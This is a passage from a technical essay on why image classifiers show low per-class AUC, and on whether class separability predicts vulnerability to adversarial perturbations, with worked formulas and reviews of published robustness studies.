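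Chen and Lei's own method needs no extra annotators. It gives each test image a second label, drawn at random from the classifier's own probabilities, and then trains another model to tell the real image-label pairs from those with drawn labels. If that model does no better than chance, the classifier's probabilities are probably close to the true ones, and a low AUC reflects the images. If it does clearly better, the classifier's probabilities are off, but its ranking may still be correct, as it could be if the probabilities were all too extreme. A weak second model can also fail to detect a real difference.

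### Lookalike classes and wrong labels

When two classes really look alike, different models should confuse the same pair, and so should people. The pairwise AUCs show which pair is responsible for a low per-class AUC. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the hardest class was a type of straight-jetted galaxy that is brightest near its centre. The networks mostly confused it with the type that is brightest towards its ends. Brightness patterns vary continuously, so there is no sharp boundary between the two types.

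Class size alone can't explain the order of difficulty. The hardest class was the smallest, with 322 images, but the second-smallest, with 475, was the easiest for every network.

Wrong labels lower the AUC even when nothing is wrong with the images or the model. Ushio and colleagues work out by how much in the case of random errors. If someone replaces a share *ν* of the labels with random ones, keeping the class frequencies the same, then

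best AUC with noisy labels = (1 − *ν*) × best AUC with clean labels + *ν*/2

If there are ten equally large classes and a tenth of the test labels are redrawn at random, a model that separates the true classes perfectly has an AUC of 0.95. Random errors in the training labels are less harmful in principle because they don't change the best ranking, but they make it harder to learn.

Real label errors tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of cases. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". According to a radiologist's review, 92% of the fractures were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease were. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 for abnormal images overall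 and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The disease is also subtle on an X-ray, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap in AUC comes from the labels.

A specialist can check the labels by relabeling a random sample of the images without seeing the scores, and the AUC can then be recomputed. Relabeling only the positives with the lowest scores and the negatives with the highest finds errors quickly, but it makes the new AUC too high because it corrects the label errors that lower the AUC and leaves those that raise it.

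### Unlike subgroups within a class

A single label can cover images that have little in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network that detects pneumothorax, or air around the lung, on chest X-rays. Its AUC for the condition was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a chest drain (the tube used to treat it) and 0.77 for patients without one. The patients without a drain are untreated and so are the ones in danger. The network had evidently learned to recognise the drain, which 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had.

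If all three values came from the same images, the overall AUC would be the average of the two subgroup AUCs weighted by group size, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper reports 0.87, so the comparisons must have differed in some way that it doesn't explain. Even so, the gap of 0.17 between the subgroups is too large to ignore.

The same problem can occur when the AUC is high. A hip fracture detector in the same paper had an AUC of 0.994 and, at its operating point, found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

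Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such subgroups:

- Specialists list the subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. This misses any subgroup that nobody thought of.
- A specialist looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how they noticed the missing chest drains, but a rare subgroup may never catch the reviewer's eye.
- A clustering algorithm groups the images of a class by their features, and the evaluator compares error rates between clusters. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, against 17% in the high-error cluster. On the bone X-rays the clusters did not line up with the known subgroups.

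Recorded patient data may not help much. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a method for finding hidden subgroups in medical images, notes that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have.

### Scarce training data and shifted test sets

A class can have a low AUC because the model saw too few examples of it. To check, an engineer can retrain the model on half of the class's training images. If the AUC drops noticeably, the other half was helping, and more images would probably help too. If it barely changes, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help. Rarity alone is a poor guide to AUC. Only 11% of the abnormal bone X-rays contained metal hardware, yet the network's AUC for hardware was 0.98, because screws and plates are easy to see.

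A model may also rank images well when they resemble its training data and badly when they come from another camera or hospital. Computing the AUC on held-out images from the original source as well can test for this. A high AUC on those images and a low one on the new images is evidence of a distribution shift.

A change in the mix of images alone can lower the AUC. If the same pneumothorax detector performed equally well in each subgroup as before, its AUC would be about 0.86 in a clinic where only half of the affected patients have drains, and 0.77 in an emergency department that sees only untreated patients. A test set of borderline cases also gives a lower AUC than one with many obvious cases. An evaluator can compare the AUC within each subgroup to tell whether the mix has changed or the images themselves have.

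### Too few test images

Sometimes there is nothing to explain, because the low value is noise. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of *A* measured on *n₊* positives and *n₋* negatives has a standard error of

SE = √{ [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n₊* − 1)(*Q₁* − *A*²) + (*n₋* − 1)(*Q₂* − *A*²) ] / (*n₊n₋*) }

*Q₁* is the chance that two random positives both outscore a random negative, and *Q₂* is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Evaluators can compute both from the data or use the approximations *Q₁* = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q₂* = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). These approximations are exact for one family of score distributions and gave similar standard errors for the others that Hanley and McNeil tried.

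In a ten-class test set with 20 images per class, each class has 20 positives and 180 negatives. For a class with an AUC of 0.75, *Q₁* is 0.60 and *Q₂* is 0.643, so the standard error is about 0.065 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.88. The classifier's true ability to separate that class from the others could be anywhere from nearly useless to quite good.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the positives. Ten times as many negatives would reduce the standard error only from 0.065 to 0.064, while four times as many positives would reduce it to 0.035.

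Symmetric intervals like this one are unreliable when the AUC is near 1. With the same numbers of images and an AUC of 0.98, the formula gives an interval of 0.94 to 1.02, although no AUC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil explain that estimates near 1 are skewed towards 0.5, and recommend an exact, asymmetric interval for them.

The lowest of several estimated AUCs tends to understate that class's true AUC. If all ten classes had a true AUC of 0.85, each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.055, and the lowest would average about 0.77 if the estimates were independent. That class would look poorly separated even though it is no different from the rest. Testing it again on new images guards against this, as does using a larger test set from the start, though the set may need to be surprisingly large. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for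 each of two curves to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90.

### Values at and below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means that negatives tend to outscore positives. With few images, this can happen by chance. For example, with 20 positives and 180 negatives, about one in six classifiers that score images at random would have an AUC below 0.43.

When an AUC is too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance, the likely cause is a mistake in the evaluation. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns an AUC of *A* into 1 − *A*. Reading the wrong column of scores can have a similar effect, because softmax scores sum to 1, so an image with a high score for its own class must have low scores for the others. In the earlier example with six images and three classes, class B has an AUC of 0.875. If the evaluator ranks the images by their class C scores by mistake,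 the AUC for class B falls to 0.375.

In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) described a published paper with an AUC whose entire confidence interval was below 0.5. They suspected that its authors had reversed the disease label.

A reversed ranking still contains information. If a model has an AUC of 0.2, reversing its scores gives an AUC of 0.8, so the best possible AUC is at least 0.8. The best possible AUC is never below 0.5, because any ranking that scores below 0.5 can be reversed in the same way.

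A classifier can have an AUC of exactly 0.5 for a class and still do better than guessing at some thresholds. Suppose half of the images in a class score 0.9, the other half score 0.01, and every negative scores 0.02. Half of the class scores above every negative and half scores below, so the AUC is 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 finds half of the class with no false positives, whereas random scores that found half of the class would also flag about half of the negatives.

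These scores separate the class perfectly. Every negative scores 0.02 and no positive does, so ranking images by their score's distance from 0.02 gives an AUC of 1. The original AUC is so low because it counts only higher scores as evidence for the class, while the likelihood ratio here is high both above and below 0.02. Real scores are never this tidy, but a class with two dissimilar subgroups, one of which the model mistakes for something else, would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

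### High AUCs with poor accuracy

The opposite can happen as well. Suppose there are three equally large classes, and every image in a class gets the same scores:

| True class | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Argmax decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A (wrong) |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A (wrong) |

The true members of each class have the highest scores in that class's column, so every one-vs-rest AUC is 1. But the classifier predicts "A" for every image, and its accuracy is one third. This is possible because AUC depends on how the scores rank within a column, while argmax picks the highest score in each row. Adding 0.25 to every score for B and C would make all the predictions correct without changing any AUC.

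Nouri (2025), in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition*, trained a plain neural network on maps of the horizontal and vertical edges in pictures of handwritten letters. On 20,720 test images of 26 letters, the macro average of the one-vs-rest AUCs was 0.998, but the accuracy was only 92.5%. The lowest AUCs were 0.9917 for I, 0.9921 for L and 0.9940 for G.

Much of the difference comes from I and L, which are often little more than a vertical stroke. The network classified 187 I's as L and 221 L's as I. With roughly 800 test images per letter, that is nearly a quarter of the I's and more than a quarter of the L's. If an image of an I scores 0.45 for I and 0.50 for L, it is misclassified, but its I score is still higher than that of almost any image of an M or a T. Because L is only one of the 25 other letters, an AUC of 0.9917 for I is consistent with a pairwise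 AUC against L as low as 0.79.

The AUC for I has a standard error of about 0.002 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The order of I, L and G could therefore change on another test set, but the AUC for I is almost three standard errors below that of the average letter. It is less clear whether the low AUCs are due to the letters or the network. Nouri's network takes only edges as input and has none of the convolutional layers that most image classifiers use, and the study included no convolutional network trained on the same images for comparison.

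A per-class AUC is low only relative to the other classes in the test set, other models on the same images, or an estimate of the best possible value. An AUC of 0.992 is low for this task, and even further below the results of Nouri's other experiment, on handwritten digits, where the worst class had 0.9994. For pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, 0.992 would be excellent.

### "Acceptable", "excellent" and "outstanding"

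Many authors use a fixed scale instead. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2025 review, follows a 2010 article by Mandrekar in calling an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, and anything higher outstanding. *Blast sampling for structural and functional analyses*, a paper on protein sequences, had already used the same words and cut-offs in 2007. White and colleagues conclude that such thresholds have "no clear origin" and no scientific basis, and attribute them to a preference for round numbers.

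The scales also differ. Mandrekar calls an AUC of 0.85 excellent. *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*, a 2026 study of older people in care, calls it "good", and *Logging-data-driven lithology identification of conglomerate reservoir*, a 2025 study that identifies types of rock, calls it "moderate accuracy". *Identifying the Oxidative Stress-related Hub Genes in Dilated Cardiomyopathy by Bioinformatics Analysis*, from 2026, calls it "outstanding". White and colleagues quote one paper that calls 0.65 poor and another that calls it acceptable. Nouri's result for the letter I would still get the top grade on all of these scales.

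Many test sets are also too small to distinguish between these grades. For a class with 20 positives, the interval of 0.62 to 0.88 runs from "poor" to "excellent".

Cut-offs may also influence published results. White and colleagues searched more than 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values. They counted how many fell into each interval of 0.01 and compared the counts with a smooth curve. They found clear surpluses just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls just below, amounting to thousands of unexpected values. They believe some researchers reanalyse their data until the AUC passes a threshold, or try many models and report the best.

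Journals that prefer impressive results could produce a similar pattern. To test this, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for impact or novelty, and found a similar surplus above 0.8. Authors are therefore the more likely cause, although we can't tell from the counts which individual values are inflated. The software also searched only abstracts, where authors tend to put their best figures. In a manual check, it correctly handled 98% of the abstracts that contained an AUC.

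The study covers medical prediction in general, not image classifiers specifically, but anyone who can retrain a network with another random seed has the same opportunity. An earlier review of 58 papers, which White and colleagues cite, recommended reporting AUC values without verbal labels.

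## The case that poorly separated classes are easier to attack

If "cat" has an AUC of 0.70, many cat images get no higher a cat score than many dog and fox images do. The classifier's top two scores for such a cat image are often close, so a slight shift in them can change the predicted class. If a slight change to the pixels can produce that shift, the image is an easy target. A well-separated class has fewer such images, so on this argument an attacker should need larger changes.

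In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect resistance to attack. One of their main findings is that a large distance between classes helps, because the attacker then needs a large perturbation to move an image from one class to another. They also point out that researchers have no standard way to measure this distance on a real data set. It can mean distance between pixels, features or scores, and the argument holds only if all three agree.

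### From a small margin to a small perturbation

An image's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest of the other logits. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. Suppose that a change of size 1 to the image, in the attacker's norm, can never move the margin by more than *L*. Then

smallest successful change ≥ margin / *L*

For a two-class linear classifier and an L2 budget, the smallest change that brings an image to the decision boundary equals its margin divided by *L*. If *L* is 10, a cat image with a margin of 0.5 can withstand any change smaller than 0.05, and a truck image with a margin of 5 can withstand any change smaller than 0.5.

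The comparison between cats and trucks works only if *L* is about the same for both. If small changes to the truck image can move its margin by 100 per unit, the truck may be no safer than the cat. The argument therefore depends on distance in score or feature space tracking distance in pixel space, by roughly the same factor for every class. We can't check this with AUC, because computing it doesn't involve altering any pixels.

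People also run together three different claims about separation:

- If the images of two classes lie close together, no classifier can resist attacks on both.
- A network whose features keep the classes apart is more robust than a network whose features mix them.
- Within a single network, the class with the lowest one-vs-rest AUC is the easiest to attack.

Only the last is about per-class AUC, but most of the evidence concerns the other two.

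### Data separation as a limit on every classifier

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves the claim about data. It considers an attacker who may move any image by up to *ε*. If two images from different classes are within 2*ε* of each other, the attacker can move both to the same point between them. The classifier has to give that point a single label, so it gets at most one of the two right, regardless of its design or training.

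To get a lower bound on the error rate for a whole set of images, Bhagoji and colleagues pair images of one class with images of the other, so that each pair is within 2*ε* and no image belongs to two pairs. If each class has *k* images and *m* is the largest possible number of pairs, every classifier gets at least *m* of the 2*k* images wrong under attack. With 2,000 images per class and 400 pairs, for example, the error rate is at least 10%. For continuous distributions, finding the bound is a problem in optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. They prove that the bound is exact if the classifier can be any function.

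They also work out the case where both classes follow bell curves of the same shape. Combined with Hand and Till's formula for the AUC, the result gives the view its cleanest support. In this table, the curves are equally wide in every direction, and the attacker has an L2 budget of half a standard deviation:

| Distance from each class centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations | Best possible AUC | Lowest error without an attack | Lowest error under attack | Correctly classified images that the attack flips |
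|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

In this model, a classifier with a low AUC is easy to attack, even if we count only the images it classified correctly before the attack. But this holds only if the attacker's norm matches the shape of the data. An L∞ attacker can erase the class difference in any feature where the class centres are within *ε* of the midpoint. If the distance of 2 in the last row came from a shift of 0.2 in each of 100 features, an L∞ budget of 0.2 would erase the difference in every feature, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

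Bhagoji and colleagues then computed the bound for real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under L∞ budgets the classes were so far apart that the bound was of little interest, so they concentrated on L2. They also used adversarial training, in which networks are trained on attacked images, with PGD as the attack. These networks had higher error than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget.

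The gap was widest on CIFAR-10. Its two classes are the best separated in pixel space, since an attacker needs a much larger L2 budget than on the other two data sets before the bound reaches 50%. Yet adversarial training stopped working beyond a budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST. The data does set a limit, but that limit explains little of why these networks fail at the budgets people usually test.

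*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends this theory with bounds that depend only on the geometry of each class's distribution, such as how quickly its tails thin out.

A low AUC can imply a limit of this kind only if it is the best AUC that any model could achieve. For two equally common classes, Chen and Lei's inequality implies that every classifier has an error rate of at least 1 minus the best possible AUC. If that AUC is 0.75, every classifier will get at least a quarter of the images wrong, and an attacker can only increase that share. A particular network's AUC of 0.75 implies no such limit. A perfect AUC doesn't rule out a limit under attack. On MNIST, a classifier can separate the two digits without error on ordinary images, but the lower bound on error under attack still rises above zero once the attacker's budget is large enough.

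### Feature separation and the ranking of whole networks

Researchers have also tried to predict a network's robustness from its features on ordinary images, which would avoid the need to attack it. In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) compared twelve ImageNet networks, ten convolutional and two transformers. They removed each network's last layer, ran the test images through the rest, and grouped the resulting features with two clustering algorithms, without using the labels. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Their best indicator of robustness is the product of the two clusterings' purities divided by the network's accuracy.

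They compared this indicator with the share of its accuracy that each network kept on ImageNet-C, a set of test images damaged by blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. The *R*² was 0.87, so the indicator accounted for 87% of the variation among the networks. The relationship was weaker for adversarial attacks. At medium budgets, *R*² was 0.66 for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and 0.44 for the fast gradient sign method. It was lower at very small budgets, where almost every network resists the attack, and at very large ones, where almost every network fails.

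Some of the 0.87 arises because better networks do better on most measures. In the accuracies that Ho and colleagues publish, ordinary accuracy alone, without any clustering, gives an *R*² of about 0.71 with robustness to corruption. The features seem to add something, but twelve networks are too few to say how much.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, measure separation more directly. For each pair of classes *i* and *j*, their algorithm computes

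*sᵢ* + *sⱼ* − *dᵢⱼ*

where *sᵢ* is the average distance between the features of class *i*'s images and their centre, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the two centres. The ROBY score is the average over all pairs, after rescaling. A low score means compact classes that are far apart.

The ROBY experiments trained ten network architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with PGD. The correlation between the ROBY score and the attack's success rate was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the data set and the norm. On every data set, the score and the success rate ranked the ten networks in the same order. Such agreement is unusual for networks this different, and an independent replication would be useful.

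Ho and colleagues found a much weaker relationship using a similar measure as their baseline. It compares distances within classes to distances between classes, and its *R*² with robustness to corruption was only 0.27, compared with the 0.79 to 0.96 that corresponds to a correlation of 0.89 to 0.98. The two studies used different images and different kinds of disturbance, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the relationship evidently doesn't hold everywhere.

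One of Chen and colleagues' own results fits their thesis poorly. They gave all thirty networks adversarial training, which is among the most effective defences known, and recomputed the ROBY score. The score on ordinary images changed by less than 0.01 for 12 of the 30, although scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.73 across the networks. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it went from 0.4138 to 0.4133. The scores usually fell further on attacked images. Feature separation on ordinary images may therefore rank networks with similar training fairly well and still fail to capture much of what adversarial training does.

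*RDI* (2025) proposes another score based on distances within and between classes. The score measures how far each class centre lies from the centre of all the features, and the paper treats a higher score as a sign that images lie farther from the decision boundary.

### Defences that push classes apart

If overlapping features cause the vulnerability, training a network to keep its classes apart should reduce it. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, call the closeness of different classes in feature space "the main reason" that tiny perturbations work. Their training method gives each class a centre in feature space at several depths in the network. It pulls each image's features towards the centre of its own class and pushes them away from the other centres.

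They support the method with a guarantee. Suppose that no perturbation within the budget can move an image's features by more than *λ*. If the closest images of different classes are more than 2*λ* apart in feature space, a boundary between them can withstand every allowed attack. The geometric argument is correct, but the method only increases the distance between classes and does not limit *λ*. Multiplying every feature by ten would put the classes ten times farther apart but also make *λ* ten times larger, so attacks would be no harder.

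In the first tests, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.03, PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. The new network kept 27.2%, or 46.7% with adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was at least 90% in both cases. Mustafa and colleagues also checked for gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attack although the network itself is no more robust. They found that single-step attacks did not work better than iterative ones, and black-box attacks did not work better than white-box ones, either of which would have been a warning sign.

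Other groups have also tried to make classifiers harder to attack by separating their classes. In *Beyond cross-entropy*, Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2020) train a network to place all its classes at equal distances. They argue that an attacker then has no short path to a neighbouring class and needs a much stronger attack. Pang and colleagues (2020) train features to gather around fixed, widely spaced class centres. Mao and colleagues (2019) combine separation with adversarial training, pulling the features of an attacked image towards its true class and away from others.

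*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, retested three of these defences on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
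| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues, with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Mao and colleagues, with adversarial training | 86.21% | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

The 32.32% for Mustafa and colleagues is higher than the 27.2% they report for PGD, and closer to the 32.6% they report for a related attack. Accuracy fell to almost nothing from either starting figure, and much of the drop came from better settings for the same kind of attack. Mustafa and colleagues had used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. With 100 steps of that size and five restarts, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 17.0%. With steps twice as large as the whole budget, accuracy fell to 4.4%.

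Pang and colleagues' network without adversarial training shows how a well-separated network can look robust when it isn't. Its accuracy was 89% under an attack designed to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but zero under an attack on a different loss, based on ratios of differences between logits. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. The ratio avoids this problem because it stays the same if all the logits grow by the same factor. Training classes to be very far apart could easily produce such confidence.

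These results make it hard to argue that closeness in feature space is the main cause of adversarial examples, because two networks trained specifically to separate their classes lost nearly all their accuracy under a good attack. Overlap could still make a network more vulnerable, and separation may help when training applies it to attacked images. Mao and colleagues' network kept 47.41% accuracy under attack, compared with 44.04% for adversarial training alone on the same architecture. But other differences in training could explain this gap, and Pang and colleagues' separation gave no such advantage when they combined it with adversarial training on a smaller network.

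Singh (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, describes overlap between the features of different classes as a significant contributor to vulnerability. For each attacked image, the method finds the nearest images from other classes and removes the component of the attacked image's features that points towards them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) examines the decision rule, which turns features into a label. Changing that rule alone can substantially change robustness, so the arrangement of the features can't be the whole explanation.

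### Classes within one network

Ho and colleagues' indicator and the ROBY score each give one number per network, so neither can show whether, say, a network's cats are easier to attack than its trucks. In the most relevant of these studies, *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving*, Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg (2021) trained a network to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign and predicted which signs it would mistake for which others.

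They fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the logits of each class's training images and measured how much the curves for each pair of classes overlapped. This gave a similarity for each of the 1,806 possible mistakes, counting A taken for B and B taken for A separately. They labelled the most similar quarter "high" vulnerability and the least similar quarter "low".

On 10,000 test images the network made 388 mistakes. If all mistakes were equally likely, regardless of similarity, about 97 would have fallen in each of those two quarters. Instead, 284 fell in the high group and one in the low group. Agarwal and colleagues then changed the brightness or contrast of the images, blurred them or added random noise. The number of mistakes rose, to 788 with noise, but the high group's share stayed between 72% and 76%.

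They also trained additional networks to check each sign's shape, colour and type, and had the system give no answer when these disagreed with the main network. On the original images, this caught 94% of the mistakes in the middle group but only 79% of those in the high group. Mistakes between similar signs were more common and harder to catch.

This is good evidence that similarity in score space predicts which classes a network confuses, including when something disturbs the image. But noise pushes an image in a random direction, while an attacker looks for the most effective one, so a class that noise rarely affects may still have a boundary close by in that direction. The claim about classes therefore has a plausible mechanism and support from ordinary mistakes, but this study didn't test it with adversarial disturbances.

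The similarity Agarwal and colleagues measured is also between two classes, while a one-vs-rest AUC pools all the others. An untargeted attack succeeds if it can push an image into any one wrong class. The class with one lookalike in the earlier ten-class example has a one-vs-rest AUC of 0.956, which looks safe, but by the boundary argument many of its images should be easy to alter so that the classifier labels them as the lookalike. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025), which presents another defence based on class centres, addresses a similar problem in feature space by measuring the distance from each class centre to its nearest rival. If the boundary argument holds, a class's lowest pairwise AUC is the better guide to untargeted attacks, and its pairwise AUC against the target class is the better guide to targeted ones.

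## The case that separability and attackability are different quantities

The boundary argument is about how scores change when someone alters an image, but the AUC uses only the scores of unaltered test images.

The AUC uses only one score for each test image, that of the unaltered image. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so an attacker who starts from one test image can choose among up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

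### Editing a network around its test images

Suppose someone modifies a trained network so that it reverses the order of its class scores whenever an input differs from a test image by 1/255 in exactly one pixel value. Barring near-duplicates, the test images don't trigger the reversal, so the accuracy and every AUC stay the same. But an attacker can now change the label of any test image by altering one pixel value by 1/255.

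The opposite edit, which is just as easy, gives every input within *ε* of a test image the same scores as that image. No allowed change then affects the label, and every AUC again stays the same. This works as long as no two test images lie within 2*ε* of each other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that images of different classes in real data sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It concludes that the trade-off between the two is "not intrinsic", although its measurements cover particular data sets and can't rule out closer pairs elsewhere.

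Even with a larger test set, separability doesn't measure attackability. Tanay and Griffin describe a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative. It misclassifies every rational number (a fraction of whole numbers) but classifies every irrational number correctly. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no mistakes on a random test set of any size. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every irrational one, so an attacker can cause a mistake with an arbitrarily small change.

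Nobody would build these classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin themselves ask why a deep network would learn anything so strange. The examples show only that no AUC value logically implies anything about attacks.

### A measure without units

An AUC is a share of pairs and has no units, while a perturbation budget is a distance measured in pixel values. Converting one to the other requires knowing the scale of the differences between images, which the AUC leaves out.

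Suppose each image is a point on a line, with the decision boundary at 0. If two classes have centres at 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 10, they overlap almost completely and the AUC is 0.56. But the points are so spread out that their average distance from the boundary is about 8. If the centres are instead at 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the AUC is 1 to many decimal places, yet nearly every point lies about 0.1 from the boundary.

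An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change the label of every point in the well-separated pair, but of only about 1.5% of the correctly labelled points in the overlapping pair. Even robust accuracy is higher for the overlapping pair, at 53% compared with zero, although that classifier was hardly better than guessing before the attack.

The AUC measures the gap between classes relative to their spread, while an attacker has to cover an absolute distance. All the classes in one network share the same pixel scale, but they can differ in spread, so a low AUC doesn't necessarily mean that a class is easier to attack. One class may differ from its rivals by large, variable patches of colour, and another by a faint texture that is nearly identical in every picture.

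A classifier that gives every image the same scores has an AUC of 0.5 for every class, but no attacker can change any of its labels. Such a classifier is useless, but it shows that a lower AUC does not necessarily make attacks easier.

### Two bell curves and a linear score

For a linear classifier, we can compute the AUC with and without an attack. Suppose the images *x* in each class follow a multivariate normal distribution, with mean *μ* for one class and −*μ* for the other. Both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much images vary in each direction. The classifier gives each image the score *w*·*x*, a weighted sum of its pixel values.

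The scores of the positives have mean *w*·*μ* and standard deviation *s* = √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*). The scores of the negatives have mean −*w*·*μ* and the same standard deviation. The centres of the two curves are therefore 2*w*·*μ*/*s* standard deviations apart, and Hand and Till's formula gives

AUC = Φ(√2 *w*·*μ* / *s*)

Now let an attacker alter every image within an L2 budget of *ε*. A change *δ* moves the score by *w*·*δ*, which is at most *ε* times |*w*|, the length of the weight vector. The attacker gets the full amount by moving the image straight along *w*. Attacking every image therefore lowers each positive's score by *ε*|*w*| and raises each negative's by the same amount, so that

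attacked AUC = Φ(√2 (*w*·*μ* − *ε*|*w*|) / *s*)

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the matching formula for the error rate, which lacks the factor √2 because labelling involves one random image rather than two. The formula also covers other norms. For an L∞ budget, the sum of the absolute weights replaces |*w*|.

Suppose images have two features, with *μ* = (1, 0) and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the attack budget is 0.1. Only the first feature differs between the classes.

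| Weights *w* | AUC on ordinary images | AUC when every image is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| (1, 10) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| (1, 20) | 0.92 | 0.08 |

On ordinary images, the second feature is almost always within 0.03 of zero. Even with a weight of 10, it adds little noise to the score and lowers the AUC by about 0.001. But the attacker can push the feature to 0.1, ten standard deviations from its mean, which moves the score by 1, the full distance from the class average to the boundary.

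The average margin in the boundary argument is the same in all three rows, but *L*, the most that an input change of size 1 can move the score, rises from 1 to about 20. The AUC depends only on the margin and the spread of ordinary scores.

### Faint but reliable features

In this example the extra weight on the second feature is useless, and a well-trained classifier would drop it. But suppose the second feature does carry a faint signal, so that *μ* = (1, 0.01). The difference between the classes in this feature is tiny, but relative to the feature's spread it is as large as the difference in the first. The weights that maximise the AUC are now (1, 100). They raise the AUC from 0.92 to 0.98, but the same attack lowers it to 0.00, so the classifier with the higher AUC is also more vulnerable to the attack.

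Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, sets out the general rule. If features vary independently and feature *i* has variance *λᵢ*, the best weights on ordinary data are *μᵢ*/*λᵢ*, so a feature with a very small variance gets a very large weight. The best weights under an L2 attack are

*wᵢ* = *μᵢ* / (*λᵢ* + *τ*)

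where *τ* is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Adding *τ* hardly matters for a feature that varies a lot, but it drastically reduces the weight of one that varies very little. In the example, *τ* is about 0.11 and the weights become roughly (1, 0.1). The AUC is then 0.92 on ordinary images and 0.90 under attack.

The two sets of weights match only if all the directions that distinguish the classes have the same variance. AUC and attackability moved together in the earlier table because its bell curves had the same variance in every direction.

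Kumano also tested the theory on simulated data with 100 features, ten of them informative. The models were linear transformers, simplified networks that read labelled examples of a new task and classify further cases without retraining. With 1,000 examples per task, accuracy after ordinary training was 98.4% without an attack and 45.1% under one. After adversarial training, it was 94.0% without an attack and 77.6% under one. In this model the AUC rises and falls with accuracy, so the ordinary models would have had the better AUC, though they were much easier to attack. Kumano proves that the difference persists even with unlimited tasks and examples.

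Too little data can leave a classifier vulnerable to attack even when all directions have equal variance. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) examines linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two bell curves. In one setting, its accuracy on ordinary data levels off above chance as the problem grows, while its robust accuracy goes to zero.

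### The linear explanation

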